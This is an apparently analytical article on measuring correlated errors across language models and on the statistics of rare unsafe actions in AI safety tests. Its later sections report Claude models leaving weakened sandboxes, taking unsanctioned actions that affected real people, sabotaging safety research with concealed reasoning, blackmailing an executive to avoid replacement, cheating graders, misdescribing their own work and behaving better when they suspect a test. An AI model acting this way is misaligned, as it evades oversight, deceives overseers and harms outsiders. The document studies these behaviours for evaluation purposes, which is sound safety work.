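| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
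|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models on Hugging Face both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same developer. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. On HELM, where developers often keep the architecture secret, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. According to the regression, two HELM models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer 13.5 points more often than two average models do, compared with 5.0 points on Hugging Face. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

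Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two models would give the same answer, based on the probability each assigns to each option. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair would agree. If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, they should agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 83%, their CAPA is about 0.5.

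Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Leaving out pairs from the same developer made it less likely that the trend came from companies reusing their own models, but it also meant the comparison couldn't estimate the effect of sharing a developer.

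Similar errors also affect grading. In a separate test with nine judge models, Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge from one of the model families being compared can therefore create or hide a difference between them.

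### How difficulty makes unrelated models fail together

Both measures treat all questions as equally hard, a limitation that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and two models each fail 2% of the easy questions and 38% of the hard ones. Each model fails 20% of the test, which suggests that both should fail the same question 20% × 20% = 4% of the time, or on 40 questions. But they both fail 38% × 38% = 14.4% of the hard questions, or about 72, and almost none of the easy ones. They therefore fail together on 7.2% of the test, although neither influences the other.

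If the evaluator counts only right and wrong answers, the CAPA formula gives these two models a score of 0.20. With failure rates of 15% on easy questions and 85% on hard ones, the score would be 0.49. In both cases, the score is zero when calculated on the easy questions alone or the hard ones alone.

Real questions don't come labelled as easy or hard, so an item-response model estimates their difficulty from the results:

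P(model j answers question i correctly) = σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. In the example, both models can have an ability of 0, and dᵢ is 3.9 for the easy questions and 0.5 for the hard ones. If aᵢ is 1, a stronger model with an ability of 1 would fail about 0.7% of the easy questions and 18% of the hard ones.

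The evaluator scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, subtracts the predicted probability of a right answer, and checks whether the differences, called residuals, are correlated between models. In the example, they are not. If the two models had both failed on 25% of the hard questions instead of 14.4%, their residuals on those questions would have had a correlation of 0.45, which difficulty alone could not explain.

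In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) applied this adjustment to results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498 before the adjustment, and the median correlation between residuals was −0.018 after it. The two figures are on different scales, so their difference has no exact meaning, but question difficulty seems to explain nearly all the excess agreement between a typical pair of models. Zinner also grouped the models by which questions they failed and compared these groups with the models' developers. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, was 0.012.

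This is a working paper from a small group called Future Shock. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models, about 4%, had enough results in common to compare. Some pairs could also be strongly linked even though the median is near zero. The comparison with developers' names covered 127 models from six families. Outsiders cannot recalculate the main results from the files Future Shock has published. When Zinner put 1,500 new questions to ten models, a small positive link of 0.068 remained between different families after the adjustment.

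### Difficulty for whom?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) provides stronger evidence on the same question. It shares an author, Garg, with the study by Kim and colleagues, and it reanalyses data from the same two leaderboards. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, the correlations shrank greatly, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Their adjustment treated each answer option as a separate item, so it also accounts for wrong options that almost every model tends to choose.

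They then showed that the adjustment can remove too much. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors seemed unrelated, but correlations appeared as they added other developers' models to the estimate. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a simpler kind of machine-learning model, trained to predict people's incomes.

Suppose five versions of one model family share a gap in their training, and all fail the same 100 questions. To an evaluator who tests only these five, the questions look very hard, and adjusting for difficulty accounts for all the shared failures. If the evaluator adds 20 unrelated models that each fail only 5% of these questions, the average failure rate drops to 24%, and the family's 100% stands out.

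Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can explain away any pattern of shared errors. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance what the adjustment may explain, and check whether the conclusion survives other reasonable choices. On HELM it did not, because the models differed in little more than overall ability. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that neither overall accuracy nor skill in particular subjects explained. The clusters more closely followed the models' origins, such as their contributor and model family. The researchers concluded that some of the shared errors on Hugging Face were real.

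Other studies also find some tendency for models in the same family to make similar errors after adjusting for question difficulty. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), two pairs of sibling models, one from the Phi family and one from Llama, had the highest residual correlations of 276 pairs. One source of the remaining pattern was Llama-3.2-1B, which chose option A in 90% of its guesses. Such a habit can look like a shared gap in knowledge, but shuffling the options will reveal it. However, individual questions that only one family gets wrong seem to be rare. *RankLLM* (2026) reports that 246 of 35,550 questions (0.7%) had an estimated difficulty that came almost entirely from one family's failures.

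Recent models from competing developers can share most of their errors. *FinGREAT* (2026) had 44 models classify 483 financial passages. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each made 35 errors, 27 of them on the same passages. If the errors fell at random, the two models would share two or three. Difficulty could explain the overlap if about 45 passages were hard and each model failed 78% of them. But for all but two of the 483 passages, at least one of the 44 models answered correctly. The study does not identify the cause.

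Raw overlap is easy to misread when failure rates differ. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) divides the failures two models share by all the failures either of them has. By that measure, two models whose failures are unrelated have an overlap of 67% if each fails 80% of questions, but 11% if each fails 20%. The paper's finding that weaker models share more of their failures on common-sense questions therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and Goel.

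### Faulty questions and faulty inputs

When most models fail a question in the same way, the answer key may be wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 open models on 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. They flagged the 29 questions where the models' estimates were close to each other but at least 30 times too high or too low according to the key. The researchers could independently check the answers to four of these, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

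Removing the 29 questions only reduced the typical estimate's error from a factor of 72 to a factor of 61. All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. Difficulty might scatter the estimates, but it would not by itself push every model's errors in the same direction, so this looks like a failure common to many models. The models' errors were almost as correlated between families (0.825 on average) as within them (0.833).

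Kelly and colleagues started their audit with 251 groups of elementary prompts that people could solve, and dropped 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers or unreliable grading. Within the remaining groups, different models still tended to fail the same prompt. In groups where at least three models failed, the prompt failed most often accounted for an average of 61% of the failed answers. The figure would have been 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt.

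Models can also fail together because they receive the same bad information, much as several Claude versions failed together because they shared servers. In a second working paper, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) gave eight models corrupted records to repair. Sometimes all eight received the same corrupted version, and sometimes each received one at random from the same pool. The average failure rates were similar, at 59.9% and 59.2%, but all eight models failed on 117 of 1,677 tasks when they shared a version, compared with 77 when each received a random one. The study did not meet its own criteria for confirmation, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

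### Defining a type of error

Whether an error recurs depends on how the evaluator describes it. When the model for lawyers invents a court case, the error will recur in every version of every family if the evaluator records it as "wrong answer", but will probably never recur if the evaluator records it as "invents a 1987 Ohio appeal about a boundary fence". "Cites a court case that does not exist" is a more useful description, because the next version could either repeat the error or avoid it.

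*TeXFix-Bench* (Venkateshmurthy, 2026) shows how far two people's categories can differ. Two coders, working without a shared list of categories, labelled 168 faults that stop a document from compiling in the typesetting system LaTeX. People made these errors, not a model, but sorting them into categories is the same task. One coder used 22 labels, or about eight faults per label, while the other used 120, or 1.4 per label. By the second coder's labels, most kinds of fault would look like one-off errors.

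After Venkateshmurthy merged the labels into 18 categories, the coders agreed on 41% of the faults. Chance would have produced 11%. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, has the same form as CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.41 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

To help labellers agree, an evaluator can draft the categories from one batch of errors and define each, with an example and a rule for borderline cases. Two people then label a new batch independently. They should not know which model gave each answer, because their expectations can affect which errors they notice. Suppose two families both invent cases in 5% of answers, but the labellers recognise 90% of the inventions from the family they suspect and 60% from the other. With 2,000 answers from each family,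 they would count 90 inventions from the first and 60 from the second, a false difference of 2.5 standard errors.

When coders disagree, the definition they are applying often needs to be clearer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares people and 13 language models that applied the same written definitions to political texts. The people and the models struggled with the same ambiguous texts, and clarifying a vague definition reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models.

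*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) tells coders to classify errors by their root cause, not by secondary symptoms. This is sensible when the cause is visible, but an evaluator who is still trying to find out whether a fault lies in the model or in its search tool should classify errors by what the answers contain. Using a label such as "training error" would assume the cause the evaluator is trying to find.

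*AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for testing agents on reasoning tasks, includes a set of 17 codes for AI errors. Two people used the codes to label records of agents' work and agreed on 86.8% of their decisions. Most codes do not apply to most records, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47. If both coders used the codes equally often, then when one marked an error, the other marked the same error only about 55% of the time. An evaluator who used these codes to follow one type of error across model versions would need to keep the same coders, just as they would need to keep the same judge model.

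Coders agree more easily on broad categories than on narrow ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agreement between coders was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for narrower ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. But high agreement is also possible with fairly specific types. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes MAST, an earlier set of 14 failure types for teams of AI agents, which experts applied with a kappa of 0.88.

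Kelly and colleagues used two judge models instead of people to label the causes of wrong answers. The judges gave the same cause in 84% of cases (kappa 0.81). This agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement between two people would be, because models from different developers can make the same mistakes. The researchers spot-checked the labels but did not have people label a sample independently.

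### Evidence for a family-specific failure

A list-counting test shows how a claim about a family can fail. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave several open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Some models often gave a nearby even number when the true count was odd. The table compares accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items with accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15.

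| Model | Accuracy on even lengths minus accuracy on odd lengths |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +36 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +40 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +10 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | +39 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −30 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 points |

This failure appears in the two smaller Qwen models and Google's Gemma 27B, but only weakly in the largest Qwen. An evaluator who tested only the two smaller Qwen models might mistake it for a Qwen failure. The failure also isn't common to all Gemma models, because Gemma 9B tends to give one fixed middling number for longer lists, which happens to be right for some odd lengths. The broader label "miscounts lists" would make all these models seem to share one problem, even though an adjustment inside the network that corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models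 corrected only 5.5% in Gemma 27B.

The fourth model in the table, which DeepSeek built from a Qwen model, has almost the same gap as Qwen 32B. Comparison models therefore have to differ in origin as well as in name. Kim and colleagues found a more puzzling case, in which a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

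The evaluator also needs enough comparison models. Suppose three versions of one family have the three highest rates of some error among 12 models. If family made no difference, this would happen once in 220 times. If the evaluator picked the family because it stood out among four, the chance rises to about one in 55. With only one version from the suspected family, the strongest possible result is that it has the highest error rate among ten models, which would happen by chance one time in ten. Asking the models more questions would not improve these odds.

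The evaluator also needs to match questions for difficulty. A family that fails 35% of questions about obscure court cases, when a comparison family fails 21%, may be worse at law in general. To check, the evaluator can add other legal questions on which both families fail 20%. The suspected family's failure rate is then 15 points higher on obscure cases than on the other questions, and the comparison family's is one point higher. With two models, detecting the 14-point difference between those gaps with 80% power takes about 290 questions of each kind.

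All these questions should be new. If every model failed 10% of questions purely by chance, a set collected from one model's failures would show that model failing 100% and the others 10%. On a second attempt, the first model would also fail about 10%. Kelly and colleagues, who had also selected prompts that were difficult for models, reduced this bias by testing mostly models released after they had finished collecting the prompts.

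Testing models on new questions of the same type can also reveal similarities that are missed by comparing answers to individual questions. *CritICL* (2026) compares how often models make each type of reasoning error and finds that small and large models from one family are more alike in this respect than models from different families. Two versions may therefore share a weakness even if they fail different questions, and an evaluator will see it only by counting errors by type.

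## Unsafe actions by successive Claude models in safety tests

Some types of error are worth counting even when they are rare, because a single instance could do serious harm. One is an AI agent leaving the area its testers have allowed. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic had tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that keeps a model away from other systems, and weakening it lets testers see whether the model will leave when it can.

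*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, and 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier version.

An evaluator can ask whether the rate has changed and, separately, whether 3.1% is acceptable.

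### Whether the rate changed

The fall from 39% is far too large to be due to chance. About 20 scenarios per model would be enough to detect it with 80% power, according to the formula for comparing two measured rates. Distinguishing 3.3% from 3.1% would take about 120,000 independent trials of each model.

If both newer models faced the same number of scenarios, once each, there were at least 359 scenarios, because no smaller number can produce both 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. With 359, Opus 5.5 would have failed 12 scenarios and Mythos 5.2 would have failed 11, and the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.2's failure rate would run from 1.7% to 5.4%. Even with 10,000 scenarios per model, the gap would be less than one standard error, so these results don't show that the two models' failure rates differ.

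A model can have a systemic failure even if its overall failure rate is low. Suppose Mythos 5.2 failed 11 of 359 scenarios, and the evaluator reran those 11 ten times each. If every scenario had the same 3.1% risk, the 110 reruns would produce three or four failures. If a few scenarios reliably triggered unsafe actions, most of the reruns would fail, and the evaluator would have found conditions that repeatedly cause the error.

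The evaluator could also compare the two models' lists of failed scenarios. If one model's 12 failures and the other's 11 fell at random among the 359 scenarios, the lists would overlap only about three times in ten. An overlap of four or five scenarios would suggest a weakness that the models share, or a few scenarios that are hard for any model.

### Results on other tests

Anthropic had reported a similar fall in April 2026, on tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the company's report about Claude Mythos Preview, lists how often models "hacked" these tasks, or used an improper workaround, despite instructions not to. The rate was 31.6% for Opus 4.6, 20.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3.8% for Mythos Preview.

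Training may explain part of the improvement. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that all the severe incidents of reckless behaviour Anthropic observed involved earlier versions of the model, which predated some of its most effective training interventions. Two versions from the same training run make a better comparison than two releases because they differ in fewer other ways. But to attribute the improvement to one intervention, Anthropic would have to run the same test on the versions immediately before and after it. Incidents from internal use can't replace that test, because the versions may have been used for different tasks and in different amounts.

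The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a later model, Mythos 5, in a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%), and that these actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The result therefore doesn't show how often Fable 5, the general release, would do the same in ordinary use. The interval also doesn't account for differences between exercises, which could change the rate much more.

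Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model did better than Mythos 5 on the company's automated audit but slightly worse than Opus 5. The computer tasks, the AISI exercise, the audit and the weakened sandbox measure different behaviour, so their results cannot go on one control chart. Together, the results give little reason to expect that a low rate of unsafe actions in one Claude model will carry over to the next.

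### Setting a specification limit

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. This comparison shows only whether the failure rate has changed. Whether the new rate is acceptable depends on the specification limit, which somebody has to set according to how much harm one failure does and how many opportunities the model will have to fail.

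Suppose a company gives Claude 200,000 tasks a month, and in 1% of them a mistake leaves somebody else's credentials within reach. That makes 24,000 opportunities for misuse a year. If the company will tolerate one misuse a year, its specification limit is 1 in 24,000, or about 0.004%. At a rate of 3.1%, it should expect 744 misuses a year. If a separate safeguard stopped 99% of the attempts, about seven would still get through. The company could then look for a better model or a better safeguard, or leave credentials within reach less often.

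Rates from real use are much lower than rates from the sandbox, but the two have different denominators. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response, and a long programming session may contain 200 of them. At that length, 0.01% of completions would be 2% of sessions if each incident fell in a different session. The testers also weakened the sandbox to give the model an opportunity to break a rule, which most completions in real use don't offer.

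It matters who sets the limit and when. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned behaviour is low, but complains that readers of Anthropic's biological test results don't know what higher number would have crossed the company's threshold. A limit chosen after the test has the same weakness, because almost any result can then look acceptable.

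### Process capability for pass-or-fail results

Manufacturers often summarise process capability in an index. For a measured quantity, such as the width of a shaft, a common one is:

Ppk = (distance from the average to the nearest specification limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

The standard deviation includes all the variation over a long period. In manufacturing, the specification limit usually applies to each part's measurement, while the limits above apply to a failure rate. If shafts average 10.00 millimetres wide with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the customer rejects any wider than 10.04, Ppk is 0.04/0.03 = 1.33, which is a common minimum. If the widths are normally distributed, about 32 shafts in a million will be too wide.

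A pass-or-fail test has no width to measure, but an engineer can work backwards from the failure rate p:

equivalent Ppk = Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / 3

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal curve into a number of standard deviations. For a failure rate of 3.1% it gives 1.87, so the equivalent Ppk is 0.62. The Ppk is 0.61 for the 3.3% rate and 0.09 for the 39% rate. A company that accepted failures in at most 0.1% of scenarios would require a Ppk of at least 1.03.

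Ppk adds little here because it is the failure rate expressed on another scale. A model with a Ppk of 0.62 misses a requirement of 1.03 because its failure rate of 3.1% exceeds the equivalent limit of 0.1%. The estimate is also less precise than two decimal places suggest. With 359 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for a Ppk of 0.62 would run from about 0.54 to 0.71.

The index can also mislead about severity. A shaft of 10.05 millimetres is nearly good enough, and a small adjustment to the machine may fix the next one. Nobody has measured how close a model came to leaving a password alone, yet the normal curve behind the equivalent Ppk implies a similar distance from the limit. A model that reads one harmless file in 3.1% of scenarios also gets the same index as one that deletes a database in 3.1%.

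*UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way in 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 4% for other Claude models. Telling 7% from 4% takes about 900 cases per model. In most of Mythos Preview's sabotage cases, its reasoning did not match what its output did. Such a failure is worse than an open one at the same rate, because a person who monitors the reasoning may miss it. A company would learn more from separate limits for open and concealed failures, or for reading a file and deleting one, than from a single index.

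### What a test without failures shows

With a strict limit, a good model will often finish a test without any failures. A model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n independent trials. For a rate of 3.1% and 100 trials, that chance is about 4%. Passing all 100 trials is therefore fairly good evidence that a model fails less than 3.1% of the time, but not that it fails less than 1%.

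To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit L, the evaluator needs this many clean trials:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − L), or roughly 3 / L

The table also gives the larger tests that the evaluator needs in order to allow a failure or two.

| Limit | Trials, no failures allowed | Trials, one allowed | Trials, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
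| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

The company in the example above, with its limit of 1 in 24,000, would need about 72,000 clean trials.

The evaluator has to choose a column before starting. An evaluator who plans 3,000 trials but extends the test to 4,740 whenever one failure appears will pass a model whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% about 7.6% of the time, instead of the method's stated 5%.

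Requiring zero failures also rejects many models that meet the 0.1% limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A developer who expects a rate like that should plan a larger test that allows some failures.

At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance of passing rises to 74%. That is reassuring if the failures are accidents, but less so if a model can deliberately keep its harmful actions that rare. Anthropic tests for this ability, and its system card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on "intentionally taking actions very rarely", among the capabilities related to evading safeguards.

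### Near-duplicate scenarios

Three thousand clean runs count as 3,000 independent trials only if the scenarios differ in ways that affect the model's behavior. Suppose the test has 30 scenarios, each worded 100 ways, and all wordings of a scenario pass or fail together. The test then has only 30 independent trials, enough to show that the rate of unsafe actions is below about 9.5%. With 300 scenarios worded ten ways each, that upper limit is 1%. If the wordings of a scenario agree only some of the time, the limit for each test falls between the figure given here and 0.1%, the limit for 3,000 independent trials.

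Repeating each scenario only a few times weakens the evidence much less than repeating it many times. Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview had 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 scenarios. If a particular unsafe action never occurred in those sessions, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.13% if all the sessions were independent, and 0.26% if the two sessions on each scenario always agreed.

Trials are harder to count in some automated audits because the auditing model can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try another approach. One scenario may therefore produce several conversations with the same opening, so it is safer to calculate the confidence interval from the number of scenarios than from the number of conversations.

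If a developer trains a model on the scenarios it failed, or on close copies of them, passing those scenarios afterwards shows only that it has learned those cases. To find out whether the tendency is gone, an evaluator needs scenarios unlike those used in training.

### Searching old records for rare failures

A developer can also search existing records for rare failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, and a later check of transcripts that this search had missed found a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, which turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or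 greater severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million, is a badly misleading measure of Claude's failure rate, because many of those transcripts came from work in which Claude had no way to reach an outside system. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by one partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. That temporary fault created the opportunity, and what Claude did with it depended on the model. The useful denominator is therefore the number of runs in which the connection was open and Claude could have noticed it.

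The search also does not prove that there were only four incidents. It found all four known ones, but this is a small test, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic could better estimate what share of incidents the search catches by planting artificial ones among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

### When the model recognises the test

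All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In its audits, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how much the model's awareness of being tested shaped its behavior. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was connected to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic does little to estimate whether this awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

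A simple formula shows why the size of the effect matters. Let q be the share of runs in which awareness of the test affects the model, r₁ the failure rate in those runs and r₂ the failure rate in the rest:

overall failure rate = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂

In the extreme case, awareness prevents every failure, so r₁ is zero. An overall rate of 3.1% then implies a rate in the unaffected runs of 5.4% if q is 43%, and 78% if q is 96%. Neither value of q comes from the weakened sandbox, so these figures are not estimates for Mythos 5.2, but they show that when nearly every run is affected, the rate in the unaffected runs can be high even if the overall rate is low.

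When the model suspects a test in a high share of runs, the usable sample also shrinks. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, only 40 runs in 1,000 are free of suspicion. If none of those 40 contains an unsafe action, the evaluator can conclude only that the rate of unsafe actions in such runs is below about 7%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 75,000 runs in all.

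Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested an older model, Claude Opus 4, in a fictional company where it learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In another version, the researchers asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It then used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it decided the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it decided it was being tested. Recognizing the test may not have caused the whole difference, because the model itself sorted the runs into the two groups, and whatever made it look more carefully for signs of a test may also have made it more cautious.

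An evaluator can avoid that problem by controlling what they tell the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating, and added one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour".

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
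| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer version looks 23 points better than the old one without the line and 46 points better with it, so making a test recognizable as a test could double the apparent improvement. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. About 35 runs of each kind are enough to detect a fall from 34% to 7%, but detecting a fall from 57% to 53% would take about 2,400, so the line could well have no effect on Fable 5.1.

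Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had exploitable flaws. peralice thinks it exploits such flaws about as often as Opus 5.5 does, although it cheated about a third as often on the honeypots. Fable also misdescribed its own solutions, which peralice discovered after first suspecting that the graders had wrongly reported cheating. Anyone who relied on Fable's descriptions would have counted too few failures.

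### Tests can also make a model look worse

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The models made these decisions when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use.

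Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between behavior in tests and in real use was also largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, an agent that assumes its score depends on finishing the task might ignore a warning that it would follow in real work.

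This may explain why peralice's line had such a strong effect on Fable 5.2. The line stated that the model was in a test and implied that the test was about its behaviour. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the explanation still needs to be tested. An evaluator could give the same model a line that mentions only a benchmark, a line that mentions behaviour and a line that mentions speed.

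According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree over whether newer Claude models behave better because of training or because they recognize when they are being tested. Either explanation could account for the fall from 39% to 3.1%. In tests that are harder to recognize, the rate should stay near 3% if training is the main cause and rise if recognition is.

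### How evaluators respond

Testing that prediction would not take many runs. If removing the signs of a test doubled Mythos 5.2's rate from 3.1% to 6.2%, about 720 runs with the signs and 720 without them would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Removing the signs is harder. For the Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic gave the model real computer tools inside a sandbox, which should look less artificial than simulated ones. An evaluator also has to vary other settings, since Kaplan's small models hid most of their harmful training when they could reason before answering.

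Some automated auditors return to an earlier point in the conversation when the model seems to recognise the test. This produces more transcripts in which the model voices no suspicion, but it also makes them a selected sample. The evaluator should report how many conversations the auditor abandoned and whether the model had behaved well or badly in them.

In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests removing information about particular evaluations and training environments from the training text of potentially dangerous models. Cam is confident that this would help somewhat but says the case relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. A model trained on the filtered text might still recognise a test from its artificial details. Developers could measure the benefit by training two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text,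 and comparing how much each model's behaviour changes when the signs of a test are removed.

OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, but the evaluator has to find comparable decisions in them. A serious failure may also do harm before anyone counts it, as when Waymo's driverless vehicles passed stopped school buses.

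Until evaluators know how much evaluation awareness affects their results, they can state it as a limit on their conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the outside testing organisation Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model voiced suspicion of being tested so often that Apollo did not treat the result as much evidence of good behaviour.

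## Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

A driverless taxi on a public road is in real use, so evaluators don't have to worry that it behaves differently in tests, but nobody controls the number of trials. In 2025 and 2026, vehicles run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in every US state. Waymo changed the software, but its vehicles kept passing stopped buses. The fix may have failed or only partly worked, or the later events may have had another cause.

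### Events before and after the fix

The fullest public record comes from the Austin Independent School District (ISD) in Texas. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. All 19 happened between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

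Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software is designed to keep Waymo's vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a vehicle waited for a school bus, the software could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way, and the vehicle would drive on. The feature already existed, but according to Waymo the error began with a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Most vehicles received that release in mid-September. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

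| Period | Software | Publicly known violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November 2025 | Faulty release on most vehicles from mid-September | 14 |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix in stages | 5 |
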